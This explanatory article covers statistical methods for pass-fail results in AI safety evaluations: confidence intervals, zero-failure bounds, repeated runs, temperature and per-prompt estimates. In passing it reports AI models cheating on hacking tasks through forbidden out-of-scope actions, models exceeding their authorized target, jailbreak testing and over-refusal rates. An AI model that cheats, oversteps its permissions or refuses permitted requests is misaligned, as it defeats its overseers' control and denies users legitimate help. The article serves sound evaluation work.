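# Statistical models for pass-fail results in AI safety evaluations

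## What does a table of passes and fails record, and what is it used to estimate?

AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model behaves well, for example by declining to help build a weapon, answering an innocent medical question, or staying within its permissions while it works on a computer. Developers, government institutes and independent researchers run these evaluations, often on hundreds or thousands of test cases. Many evaluations score each response as pass or fail, and reports then give the share of passes, usually beside the shares for rival models.

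That share is an estimate. *evalci* (2026), a paper about a software library for comparing such results, treats an evaluation as an experiment with a noisy outcome and criticises the habit of printing the outcome without an error bar. Statisticians have several ways to turn passes and fails into estimates. Three of them matter most for AI evaluations: the average pass rate, the mixed-effects logistic model and item response theory. (The word "model" is awkward in this field, since it can mean the AI under test or a statistician's equation. "Statistical model" is the safer name for the equation.)

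### What counts as a pass

In a refusal test, the tester sends a model requests that it should refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes such a test across 16 policy areas and seven languages. A response passed if it did not facilitate the requested harm, so both outright refusals and helpful redirections counted as passes. Fable 5.1 passed 94.67% of the time with no system prompt (standing instructions that a developer places before the user's message) and 99.53% of the time on Anthropic's consumer site, which has one.

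Graders can mark a borderline response as a failure, and a pass-fail table does not record how serious each failure is. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, the model declined to name a drug dose for injection but then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic grades conservatively and marked many responses of this type as failures because of their procedural detail, even where they discouraged drug use. Each of those failures would be entered as a 0, the same as a complete recipe for a nerve agent.

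In an over-refusal test, the requests touch on sensitive subjects but deserve an answer, so a pass is a response that engages with the request. Anthropic reports the share of refusals on this kind of test, which was 0.34% for Fable 5.1 on the consumer site, giving a pass rate of 99.66%. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) covers eight benchmarks and assigns a 1 to whatever response each benchmark rewards: in general a refusal on harmful requests, an answer on benign ones, and a true statement on a test of truthfulness. Harmful and benign requests need separate pass rates. A model that refuses everything passes all of the harmful requests and none of the benign ones, and a model that answers everything does the opposite, so both would score 50% if equal numbers of each were pooled.

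Agent tests are harder to reduce to one digit because the model takes a long series of actions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking tasks with a defined scope and rules. For AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an automated monitor read each trajectory (the model's full sequence of reasoning and actions) and identified whether the model had cheated at any point. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or forbidden action to reach the goal by an unintended route. If a pass is a trajectory without cheating, one forbidden command among a hundred legitimate ones makes the trajectory a 0. The same trajectory can also receive a capability score for whether the model found the hidden "flag" that marks success, and a 1 on that score may be the worrying result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise describes agent tests that score the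 model's actions as well as its final reply.

In all these tests, the verdict comes from a person, a fixed rule or another AI model, and these judges make mistakes. For example, AISI presents its counts of cheating as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases.

### How the results are laid out

Suppose a tester compares two models, A and B, on a refusal test of 100 harmful requests. The tester wrote 20 templates, such as a request for a fraudulent email, and made 5 variants of each by changing the victim or the excuse. Each request is called a prompt. Each model answers every prompt 5 times, and each attempt is called a run. Runs of the same prompt can differ because a language model normally picks its words partly at random.

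In the first run, A passes 90 prompts and B passes 86. Over all five runs, A passes 450 times out of 500 and B 430 times, so the pass rates are again 90% and 86%.

Real evaluations have both of these layers. Anthropic's test of malicious requests to its coding agent produces 610 results per model by running 61 different prompts 10 times each. Its test of influence operations starts from 16 scenarios and generates 10 conversations from each, much as the invented tester makes 5 variants from a template.

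The notation for one result is y(m,i,r), where m is the model, i the prompt and r the run. It equals 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Four of the 100 prompts might look like this:

| Template | Prompt | Model A, runs 1 to 5 | Model B, runs 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 0 1 1 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 0 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 1 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |

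Here y(A,6,2) = 0, because A failed prompt 6 on its second run. The complete table has 2 × 100 × 5 = 1,000 entries, but they amount to far fewer than 1,000 independent pieces of evidence. Runs of the same prompt mostly agree. Results for the two prompts from template 2, which both models often fail, also tend to agree, though less closely.

### Probabilities, log-odds and intervals

Each cell of the table is used to estimate p(m,i), the probability that model m passes prompt i. This is the share of runs the model would pass if the tester could repeat the prompt forever, so nobody can observe it directly. Model A passed prompt 6 in 4 of 5 runs, so the natural estimate of p(A,6) is 0.8, but a true value of 0.6 or 0.95 could easily have produced the same five results.

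Some methods use the log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p), instead of the probability p. A probability of 0.5 has log-odds of 0. Model A's 90% corresponds to odds of 9 to 1 and log-odds of 2.20, and model B's 86% to log-odds of 1.82. Log-odds can take any value, so adding or subtracting effects never produces a probability below 0 or above 1. The same change in probability is also a larger change in log-odds near 0 or 1 than near 0.5. Going from 50% to 54% adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65. Both steps are four percentage points, but the second cuts the failures from 5 in 100 to 1 in 100, which may be the better description of the change for a safety test.

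The standard error measures how far an estimate would typically stray from its target if the tester repeated the whole exercise. For A's first run, 90 passes out of 100, it is 3 percentage points, on the simplifying assumption that the 100 prompts are unrelated to each other. (They aren't, given the templates, so the true figure is probably larger.)

A 95% confidence interval usually extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. For A, the interval is 84.1% to 95.9%. The 95% means that if many testers each drew their own prompts and computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true value. Strictly, it is not the probability that this one interval contains the true value.

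A credible interval does give a probability of that kind, but it requires an extra assumption. The analyst first chooses a prior, a distribution that describes how plausible each value was before the test, and then updates it with the results. If every pass rate from 0 to 100% was equally plausible for A, then 90 passes in 100 give a 95% credible interval of 82.5% to 94.4%. Given that prior and the same assumption of unrelated prompts, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this interval. The two intervals are close here, but they can differ more when there are few data or the prior is strong.

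### Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy

All of these intervals surround a "true value", but it isn't obvious what that value is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues distinguish two possible meanings in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published in February 2026 as report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected pass rate on the benchmark's fixed set of prompts. For model A, it is the average of p(A,1) through p(A,100). Generalized accuracy is the expected pass rate over the wider population of prompts that the benchmark is taken to represent, which here would be all the harmful requests the tester might have written in the same way. Under suitable sampling, the same figure, 90%, can estimate both, but the uncertainty is different for each.

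A may be perfectly consistent, so that it always passes 90 of the prompts and always fails the other 10. Its benchmark accuracy is then exactly 90%, and a second run would repeat the first. Its generalized accuracy is still uncertain, because another 100 prompts might have included 6 that A always fails, or 15. Alternatively, A might have the same 90% chance of passing each prompt that anyone could write. The choice of prompts then makes no difference, so all of the uncertainty comes from chance in the run and is the same for benchmark and generalized accuracy.

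The general rule follows from a decomposition that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, uses. Miller imagines the prompts of a benchmark as random draws from an infinite, unseen population, and splits the score on each prompt into the model's average score on that prompt, x, and random noise with variance σ². With n independent prompts and one run of each, the variance of the pass rate as an estimate of generalized accuracy is

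(Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where Var(x) is the spread of the averages across the population of prompts and E[σ²] is the typical noise within a prompt. If the target is benchmark accuracy, the prompts are fixed, their spread causes no uncertainty, and only the noise within those prompts, divided by n, remains. With the perfectly consistent version of A, the first term is 0.09 and the second is 0; with the uniform version it is the other way round. Both give a standard error of 3 points for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy the standard error is 0 in one case and 3 points in the other. A single run can't distinguish the two cases, since either way the tester sees 90 ones and 10 zeros. Repeated runs can.

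So in this set-up, the uncertainty is never smaller for generalized accuracy than for benchmark accuracy, and it is usually larger because real prompts differ in difficulty. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, as NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of AI 800-3, notes.

The right target depends on the decision. OpenAI re-tests new models against jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's training to refuse) from earlier rounds of testing. Benchmark accuracy is the right target there, because the list is fixed and the aim is to learn whether those particular attacks still work. It is also the right target for a laboratory reproducing a published score, or for a buyer whose contract sets a minimum result on a named benchmark. A company choosing between A and B for a public chatbot needs generalized accuracy, because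 its users will write their own requests and hardly any will match the tester's 100 word for word. Anyone who wants to say that A is "safer" than B at refusing such requests needs it too. NIST observes that evaluators often want to make such broader statements, but may not make clear which of the two quantities their average is meant to estimate.

The wider claim needs a named population. The 100 prompts could represent further variants of the same 20 templates, or requests from templates that nobody has written yet. The second population is broader, and 20 templates are a small sample of it. A similar choice arises in language testing. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI models to rate how appropriately language learners express themselves, gives a worked example with three models as raters. On the same data, a standard reliability coefficient is .93 if the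 analyst treats the three models as a sample of all capable models, and .98 if the analyst treats them as the only raters of interest. The tutorial accepts the higher figure only for claims about what these three models would judge, and asks authors to state which claim they are making.

Even generalized accuracy does not measure how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use. OpenAI built its main set of safety conversations around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. A pass rate on those conversations can generalize to other hard cases selected in the same way. To estimate the pass rate in everyday use, an analyst would also need to know how common such cases are and how often the model passes on the rest.

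It helps to settle all this before the first run, because an analyst who picks the target after seeing the results can always pick the one with the narrower interval. The *Best Practice* guide of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to specify in advance why they are testing and exactly what they intend to measure. The guide mostly concerns capability tests and excludes refusal tests, but this advice largely applies to them too.

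### Three ways to analyse the table

A model's average pass rate is the number of passes divided by the total number of results. Miller recommends computing its standard error from the spread of the results.

A mixed-effects logistic model adds a term for the AI model and a deviation for each prompt, drawn at random from a distribution, to give the log-odds of a pass. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) used such deviations to account for repeated observations of the same prompt.

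Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each AI model's ability and each prompt's difficulty on the same hidden scale. Its two-parameter form also estimates how sharply each prompt separates stronger models from weaker ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response theory to the responses of 192 models.

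## How precise is an average pass rate?

Model A passed 90 of 100 prompts in its first run, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. To see where the standard error comes from, suppose the tester had written 100 unrelated prompts, instead of using 20 templates, and had run each prompt once.

### The standard error and the normal interval

Let p be the probability that A passes a prompt drawn at random from the population, which is its generalized accuracy. Each result is then 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1−p. A pass lies 1−p away from the average and a failure lies p away, so the variance of one result is

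p(1−p)² + (1−p)p² = p(1−p).

The variances of independent results add up, so the number of passes in n prompts has variance np(1−p). Dividing the number of passes by n gives the pass rate, and divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

SE = √(p(1−p)/n).

The tester doesn't know p, so they substitute the observed pass rate, p̂. For A, this gives √(0.9 × 0.1/100) = 0.03. Miller uses the same formula for pass-fail scores. The formula needs no separate term for prompt difficulty, because a result that can only be 0 or 1 has variance p(1−p) whether the variation comes from the choice of prompt or from chance in the run.

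With 100 prompts, the standard error is 5 percentage points at a pass rate of 50% and 1 point at 99%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many prompts, so A would need 400 prompts to get it down to 1.5 points.

The usual 95% interval, p̂ ± 1.96 × SE, relies on the central limit theorem. As n grows, the distribution of an average of n independent results gets closer to a normal distribution, which has about 95% of its values within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre.

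This interval is approximate for two reasons. It uses a bell curve for the number of passes, which is a whole number that can't exceed n and has a lopsided distribution when p is close to 1. It also uses a standard error computed from p̂, which is itself uncertain. If A happened to draw an easy set of prompts, its pass rate will be too high and its interval too short.

### Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Beta intervals

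The Wilson interval, which dates from 1927, keeps the normal approximation but does not substitute p̂ for p in the standard error. It considers every candidate value of p and keeps those for which the observed 90% lies within 1.96 of the candidate's own standard errors. If p were 80%, the standard error would be 4 points and the observed 90% would be 2.5 standard errors away, so 80% is out. If p were 85%, the standard error would be 3.6 points and 90% would be only 1.4 standard errors away, so 85% stays in. The limits are the values at which the distance is exactly z = 1.96 standard errors:

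(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1−p)/n.

This is a quadratic equation in p, with the solutions

p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1−p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

For A, the limits are 82.6% and 94.5%, and the centre is 88.5%, which is the pass rate A would have if the tester added 3.84 imaginary results, half of them passes. The interval extends further below 90% than above it because scores vary more from test to test for a model with a true rate of 83% than for one with a true rate of 94%.

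The Clopper-Pearson interval (1934) uses the binomial distribution instead of the normal approximation. Under the binomial distribution, the probability of exactly k passes in n independent prompts is C(n,k) pᵏ(1−p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose which k prompts pass. To find the lower limit, the analyst reduces p until the probability of 90 or more passes is only 2.5%, which happens at 82.4%. To find the upper limit, the analyst raises p until the probability of 90 or fewer passes is 2.5%, which happens at 95.1%. Intervals made this way contain the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever p and n are, but they are usually wider than necessary.

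The Beta interval is a Bayesian credible interval, here with a flat prior, which treats every pass rate p as equally plausible beforehand. The analyst multiplies the prior by the probability of the observed 90 passes and 10 failures, which is proportional to p⁹⁰(1−p)¹⁰, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. The flat prior is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 1. Each pass adds 1 to the first parameter and each failure adds 1 to the second, so the result is Beta(91, 11). Cutting 2.5% of the probability off each end gives the limits of the interval.

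| 95% interval for the pass rate | 90 passes in 100 | 100 passes in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 84.1% to 95.9% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 82.6% to 94.5% | 96.3% to 100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 82.4% to 95.1% | 96.4% to 100% |
| Beta, flat prior | 82.5% to 94.4% | 96.4% to 99.97% |

### Zero failures

With 90 passes out of 100, the four methods' intervals differ by a percentage point or two. If a model passes all 100 prompts, p̂ = 1, so the standard error is 0 and the normal interval shrinks to the single point 100%. This is badly wrong, because 100 passes don't prove that the model never fails.

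The normal interval is also unreliable when a test has only a few failures. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) note in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem) that the interval runs past 100% whenever the observed failure rate is below 1/(1 + n/z²). For 100 prompts, that threshold is 3.7%. With one, two or three failures, the interval runs past 100% whether the test has 100 prompts or 10,000.

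The Wilson formula still gives a range of plausible pass rates when every trial passes (p̂ = 1). Its lower limit then simplifies to n/(n + z²). For n = 100, this is 100/103.84 = 96.3%, so the true failure rate could be as high as 3.7%.

There is also a shortcut for this case, the rule of three. If the true failure rate is q, the probability of no failures in n independent prompts is (1−q)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that makes this probability 5%:

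(1−q)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1−q) = ln(0.05) = −3.00.

For small q, ln(1−q) is approximately −q, which gives the rule of three, q ≈ 3/n. After zero failures in 100 prompts, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3%. The Wilson limit is higher, at 3.7%, mainly because a two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance that the true failure rate is above the upper limit, while the rule of three allows 5%.

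The same equation gives the number of prompts a test needs. To bound the failure rate below 1%, a tester needs 299 prompts with no failures. To bound it below 0.1%, the tester needs 2,995. If there is one failure, these numbers rise to 473 and about 4,740. A hundred prompts are too few for either bound, because a model that fails 1% of the time still has a 37% chance of getting through all 100 without a failure. If users send a million requests similar to those in the test, a model whose failure rate is bounded at 3% could produce 30,000 failures.

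OpenAI tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A gap that wide would be hard to attribute to chance even with 20 cases per model. Showing that Astra's true rate is close to zero would take more cases. By the rule of three, 50 cases would only bound the rate below 6%, while 1,000 would bound it below 0.3%. These conclusions apply only to new cases of the same kind as those in the test. A few days after release, OpenAI added a broader caution to Astra's system card, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

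### Margins in a system card

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a margin for most of its rates. The pass rate on harmful requests is 94.67% ± 0.73 points without a system prompt and 99.53% ± 0.08 on the consumer site. On harmful requests about child safety, the pass rate without a system prompt is 99.90% ± 0.15, so the range extends to 100.05%, which is impossible. On benign requests, the refusal rate without a system prompt is 0%, with no margin. The impossible upper limit and the missing margin are both signs of the normal interval.

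Margins of error matter more in small tests. One Anthropic test uses long conversations about suicide and self-harm with a simulated user, and a model passes if it responds appropriately throughout. Fable 5.1 passed 60% ± 14 of these conversations without a system prompt and 94% ± 7 on the consumer site. The normal formula gives those margins for 30 and 47 passes in 50 independent conversations. The older Claude Fable 5 passed 100% on the consumer site, but Anthropic's system card gives no margin for that score, so a reader could easily take it as certain. If that model also had 50 conversations, its Wilson interval would be 92.9% to 100%, and the interval for Fable 5.1 would be 83.8% to 97.9%.

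A Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval would fix both problems, but it generally isn't symmetric, so the developer has to report two limits instead of one margin of error. OpenAI's system card for Astra already uses a suitable format, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets beside the refusal rates for known jailbreaks.

### How often the intervals contain the true value

An interval that is too short is harder to notice than one with impossible limits, and finding out how often this happens requires cases where the true pass rate is known. To simulate such cases, Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true pass rates at random, evenly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 sets of independent results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 prompts), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. They then computed the intervals and measured each type's coverage, which is the share of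 its intervals that contained the true rate. They repeated the exercise five times to check that the random draws had little effect on the answer.

With 100 prompts, normal intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals, which are built by repeatedly resampling the observed results, also fell short of their nominal coverage. Wilson and Beta intervals came close to nominal coverage even in small tests, and Clopper-Pearson intervals exceeded it. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Beta intervals.

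For safety tests, 92.5% probably overstates the normal interval's coverage. That figure is an average over all true pass rates from 0 to 100%, but many models pass refusal tests more than 95% of the time, where the normal interval's coverage is worst. The binomial distribution gives the exact coverage for any particular case. With 100 prompts and a true pass rate of 99%, the normal interval contains the true value only 63% of the time, mostly because it has zero width whenever there are no failures. Wilson and Beta intervals contain it 92% of the time, and Clopper-Pearson intervals 98%. Clopper-Pearson may therefore be the better choice when the claim is that failures are rare and overconfidence would be harmful, even though it is wider than necessary on average.

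Miller recommends the normal interval for evaluations with a large number of questions. Bowyer and colleagues accept that it is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but argue that there is little reason to risk using it, since the alternatives are as easy to compute, perform at least as well in large tests and perform much better in small ones. They also consider it unhelpful to ask whether n is "large enough", because the answer depends on the context and is hard to know in advance. For example, whether 3,000 prompts are enough depends on the pass rate. At a pass rate of 90%, the normal and Wilson limits differ by about 0.05 percentage points, so the choice between them hardly matters, but if there are only three failures, the normal interval still extends past 100%.

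A different worry about Bayesian intervals is that the analyst's prior will influence the result. Bowyer and colleagues answer that they use flat priors so that the data alone determine the interval. Their main simulation favoured this choice because they drew the true pass rates from the same flat distribution, which guarantees that a Bayesian interval has the right average coverage. They also tried true rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, while keeping the flat prior in the analysis. The Beta intervals were then too wide in small tests, but this problem faded quickly as the number of prompts grew. The Beta intervals' coverage generally did not fall below that of the normal interval.

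In *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from AISI, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, that flat priors are often unreasonable because they treat all performance levels as equally likely, when evaluators know something about similar models and about how hard the test is. They prefer mildly informative priors, which the analyst states openly so that others can criticise them.

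The choice of prior matters most when failures are rare. After zero failures in 100 prompts, a flat prior gives a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 2.9%. An analyst who expected a failure rate of about 1% might instead start from a Beta(99, 1) prior on the pass rate, which is equivalent to a flat prior plus 98 earlier prompts without a failure. The bound then drops to 1.5%, but about half of the evidence behind it is the analyst's expectation. A developer may have good grounds for that expectation, but a regulator need not share it. Reporting the flat-prior result as well lets readers see how much the analyst's prior changes the bound.

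### Comparing an interval with a threshold

Evaluators often make decisions by comparing a pass rate to a fixed threshold. Luettgau and colleagues imagine a benchmark on which evaluators should start to worry about a model's capabilities at 25% correct answers. (Here a 1 means a correct answer, and a high score is the bad outcome.) A score of 75% is clearly above the threshold, but it would be odd to call a model harmless at 24.9% and risky at 25.1%, and evaluators can't settle such close cases from the scores alone.

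If two models score 24.9% and 25.1% on 1,000 questions, their Wilson intervals are 22.3% to 27.7% and 22.5% to 27.9%. The evidence about the two models is practically the same, and either one's true pass rate could be above or below 25%. Adding questions is not a practical solution, because an interval narrow enough to separate 24.9% from 25% would take about 720,000 of them.

Luettgau and colleagues propose comparing the whole interval with the threshold. The answer is clear if the interval lies entirely below or entirely above 25%. If it contains 25%, the result is inconclusive, and someone must have decided beforehand what happens then. If a developer may skip extra safeguards only when the whole Wilson interval is below 25%, the model must get 16 or fewer questions right on a 100-question test, or 223 or fewer on a 1,000-question test. If safeguards instead become compulsory only when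 the whole interval is above 25%, the model can get up to 33 of 100 questions right without triggering them.

These rules also give the developer different incentives. If the developer has to show that the model is below the threshold, a larger test helps the developer, because a narrower interval makes this easier to show. If the evaluator has to show that the model is above the threshold, the developer benefits from a small test. With only 10 questions, the model could get half of them right and the interval would still include 25%. For dangerous capabilities, the developer should therefore have to show that the model is below the threshold.

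The type of interval can also decide whether a model meets a requirement. If a buyer's contract requires the whole 95% interval for the pass rate to be above 84%, model A qualifies with the normal interval, whose lower limit is 84.1%, but fails with the Wilson interval, whose lower limit is 82.6%. The contract should name the method before anyone runs the test. The buyer could also set a minimum probability that the true pass rate is above 84%, which can be calculated directly from the Beta distribution. With a flat prior, this probability is 94% for model A.

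## How much evidence do repeated runs and related prompts add?

Over five runs of all 100 prompts, model A passed 450 times out of 500. If those 500 results were independent, the standard error would be √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 1.34 percentage points, and the 95% interval would be 90% ± 2.6 points. But a prompt usually gets the same result from run to run, and variants of the same template also tend to get similar results, though less consistently. In the example below, allowing for the similarity between runs widens the margin from 2.6 points to 5.4, and also allowing for the similarity between variants widens it to 8.0.

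### Variation between prompts and between runs

Suppose A passed 86 prompts on all five runs and failed 6 on all five. Of the other 8, it passed 3 four times, 1 three times, 1 twice and 3 once, for a total of 450 passes.

For a prompt with k passes in K runs, the estimated variance between runs is k(K−k)/(K(K−1)). This is 0 for the 92 consistent prompts, 0.2 for the six where one run differed from the other four, and 0.3 for the two that split three to two. The average over all 100 prompts is 0.018, which estimates E[σ²], the noise within prompts. The total variance of a single result is p(1−p) = 0.09, so the remaining 0.072 is Var(x), the variance between prompts.

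The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts, here 0.072/0.09 = 0.8. It is also the correlation between two runs of the same prompt. A second run of a prompt adds no information when ρ is 1 and as much as a new prompt when ρ is 0.

The variation among the five runs' overall pass rates measures only the noise between runs, and measures it poorly. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example with 100 prompts, 5 runs and a 50% chance of passing each time. In that example, an estimate based on the runs' overall pass rates has about 500 times the variance of one based on the variance within each prompt.

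The split between the two kinds of variation also matters for fixing the model. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers who tested 14 models with five runs per task observe that two agents can have the same accuracy even though one always fails the same tasks and the other fails different tasks each time. A developer can work on the first agent's known failures or keep it away from those tasks, but can't do either for the second agent because its failures aren't tied to particular tasks.

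### What extra runs buy

If a tester runs each of n prompts K times and averages the results, the noise within prompts shrinks by a factor of K, but the variance between prompts stays the same:

Var(pass rate) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n.

Miller works this out for prompts whose pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The variance of that uniform distribution is 1/12. The noise within a prompt is x(1−x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With K runs, the variance is therefore (1/12 + 1/(6K))/n, and dividing by the one-run variance of (1/4)/n gives

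(1 + 2/K) / 3.

A second run thus removes a third of the variance and four runs remove half, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds. For any other spread of difficulty, the factor is ρ + (1−ρ)/K, which gives Miller's formula when ρ = 1/3. Model A has a ρ of 0.8, so it gains much less:

| Runs per prompt | Variance, uniform difficulty | Variance, model A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
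| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 5 | 47% | 84% |
| 10 | 40% | 82% |
| Unlimited | 33% | 80% |

If the 100 prompts were unrelated, A's margin of error would be 5.9 points with one run per prompt, 5.4 with five and 5.3 with unlimited runs. Running 500 unrelated prompts once each, which also takes 500 calls, would have given a margin of 2.6 points.

But new prompts cost money to write and check, while runs are often cheap. If a new prompt costs as much as c runs, the variance for a given budget is lowest with K = √(c × E[σ²]/Var(x)) runs per prompt. For A, the best choice is five runs per prompt if a prompt costs as much as 100 runs, and one if it costs no more than four.

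The analysis above applies to generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, only the noise within prompts contributes to the standard error, so every extra run reduces it. A's five runs give a standard error of √(0.018/500) = 0.6 points and a margin of 1.2 points.

For generalized accuracy, Miller advises averaging the runs of each prompt first and then computing the standard error from those averages. The variance of A's 100 averages is 0.0756, so the standard error is √(0.0756/100) = 2.75 points, which gives the margin of 5.4 points. Pooling all 500 results as if they were separate prompts gives a margin of 2.6 points, which is too small.

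### Why temperature zero does not solve the problem

The temperature setting controls how randomly a model picks its words. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely next word, which in theory would remove the noise between runs.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise between runs, because the noise may turn into variance between prompts. Take a true-or-false test on which the model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so every chance above one half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0. The noise between runs disappears, but the variance between prompts triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance for one run is 1/4 in both cases, and at temperature zero extra runs can no longer reduce it. Wang found a similar pattern in results from CRUXEval, a test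 of reasoning about computer code. When pairs of models were compared, most of the variance in their differences came from noise between runs at a temperature of 0.8 and from variation between questions at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Lowering the temperature can also change the pass rate. If the chances in Miller's example are spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at normal temperature and 75% at zero. The effect can be larger in practice. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. One agent solved 31.4% of them at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. A refusal rate measured at zero can therefore differ from the rate users will see if they talk to the model at a temperature of 1.

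Setting the temperature to zero does not make the results repeatable either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial models still give varying answers at that setting. Willison (2025), a software developer, quotes the post's explanation that the number of requests a server processes together varies with its load. This changes the rounding in the model's arithmetic very slightly, which can change the choice between two almost equally likely words.

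In a long task, one changed word can lead an agent to take a different series of actions. Bjarnason and colleagues compared six combinations of a model and the software that lets it act, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the run-to-run variation in scores for any of them. Across all their settings, the gap between an agent's best and worst run was 2.2 to 6.0 points. These were capability tests, but safety tests of agents involve similarly long chains of actions.

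### How often refusals change

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) measured the same effect for refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label over the 20 attempts. The share was 13% to 24% at temperature 1 and still 5% to 12% at temperature 0.

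Some of these changes came from the judge and the three-way scale rather than the models. At temperature zero, Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical responses to 154 requests on all five seeds, but the judge still gave mixed labels for 9 of those requests. Over all 20 attempts, an average of 24.9% of requests changed label on the three-way scale. With pass-fail scoring, the average fell to 17.8% if partial compliance counted as a failure and 11.4% if it counted as a pass.

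The share of requests that ever change label is a poor guide to the error in a pass rate, partly because it can only rise as the tester adds runs. The correlation between runs is more useful, and Larsen's figures give a rough lower bound on it for Llama 3.1 8B. With five runs, the estimated variance within a prompt can't exceed the share of runs that disagree with the most common label. That share averaged 1.5% at temperature 0 and 7.4% at temperature 1. The model refused 79% of the time overall, so the total variance was about 0.16. If the refusal rate was similar at both temperatures, the correlation was at least 0.9 at temperature 0 and at least 0.55 at temperature 1. Model A's 0.8 is therefore a reasonable value for a refusal test, and a tester who wants a precise average should usually spend money on new prompts before extra runs.

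Instability also varied widely by topic. A request counted as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 attempts received the most common label. Of the 112 requests that Larsen classed as related to copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. A tester could save money by running each request with a few seeds, then adding runs only for requests whose labels differ.

The random seed used in fine-tuning is another source of chance. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned small models on harmless instructions, using five seeds for each setting, and tested them on 440 unsafe requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. One model complied with 73% or 82% of the requests, depending on the seed. Chance in the answers alone would give a standard deviation of at most 2 percentage points here, so the training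 seed probably mattered, although this was the widest gap among many settings. Rerunning the benchmark on one trained model can't reveal this variation, so a claim about a training method, unlike a claim about one released model, requires testing several trained models.

### Estimating the pass rate of each prompt

An average pass rate can hide a prompt that almost always gets a harmful answer. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, therefore estimate a separate pass rate for every prompt. Their paper extends a 2025 workshop paper by Longjohn and colleagues. Each prompt gets its own Beta prior, which its passes and failures update in the same way as for a whole test. To get a credible interval for any summary, such as the average, the lowest pass rate, or the number of prompts with a pass rate above 95%, the analyst repeatedly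 draws a pass rate for every prompt from the updated distributions and recalculates the summary each time.

Kher and colleagues applied this to GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, using 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench. The model reliably refused most of the prompts, but there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one of them less than 2% of the time. A single run can show that the model failed to refuse a prompt, but not whether it fails rarely or almost every time. The difference matters if an attacker can try again.

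They also conclude that single runs overstate reliability, because more prompts passed a single run than had a high estimated pass rate. That comparison is not quite fair, because a prompt with a 60% pass rate will usually pass a single run. The first count will therefore tend to be higher even if single runs don't overstate reliability. The single run also used temperature 0 and the repeated runs used temperature 1, so they differed in more than the number of attempts.

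Establishing that one prompt is safe takes many runs. With a flat prior, five passes in five runs give only a 26% probability that the true pass rate is above 95%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 58 passes in 58 runs.

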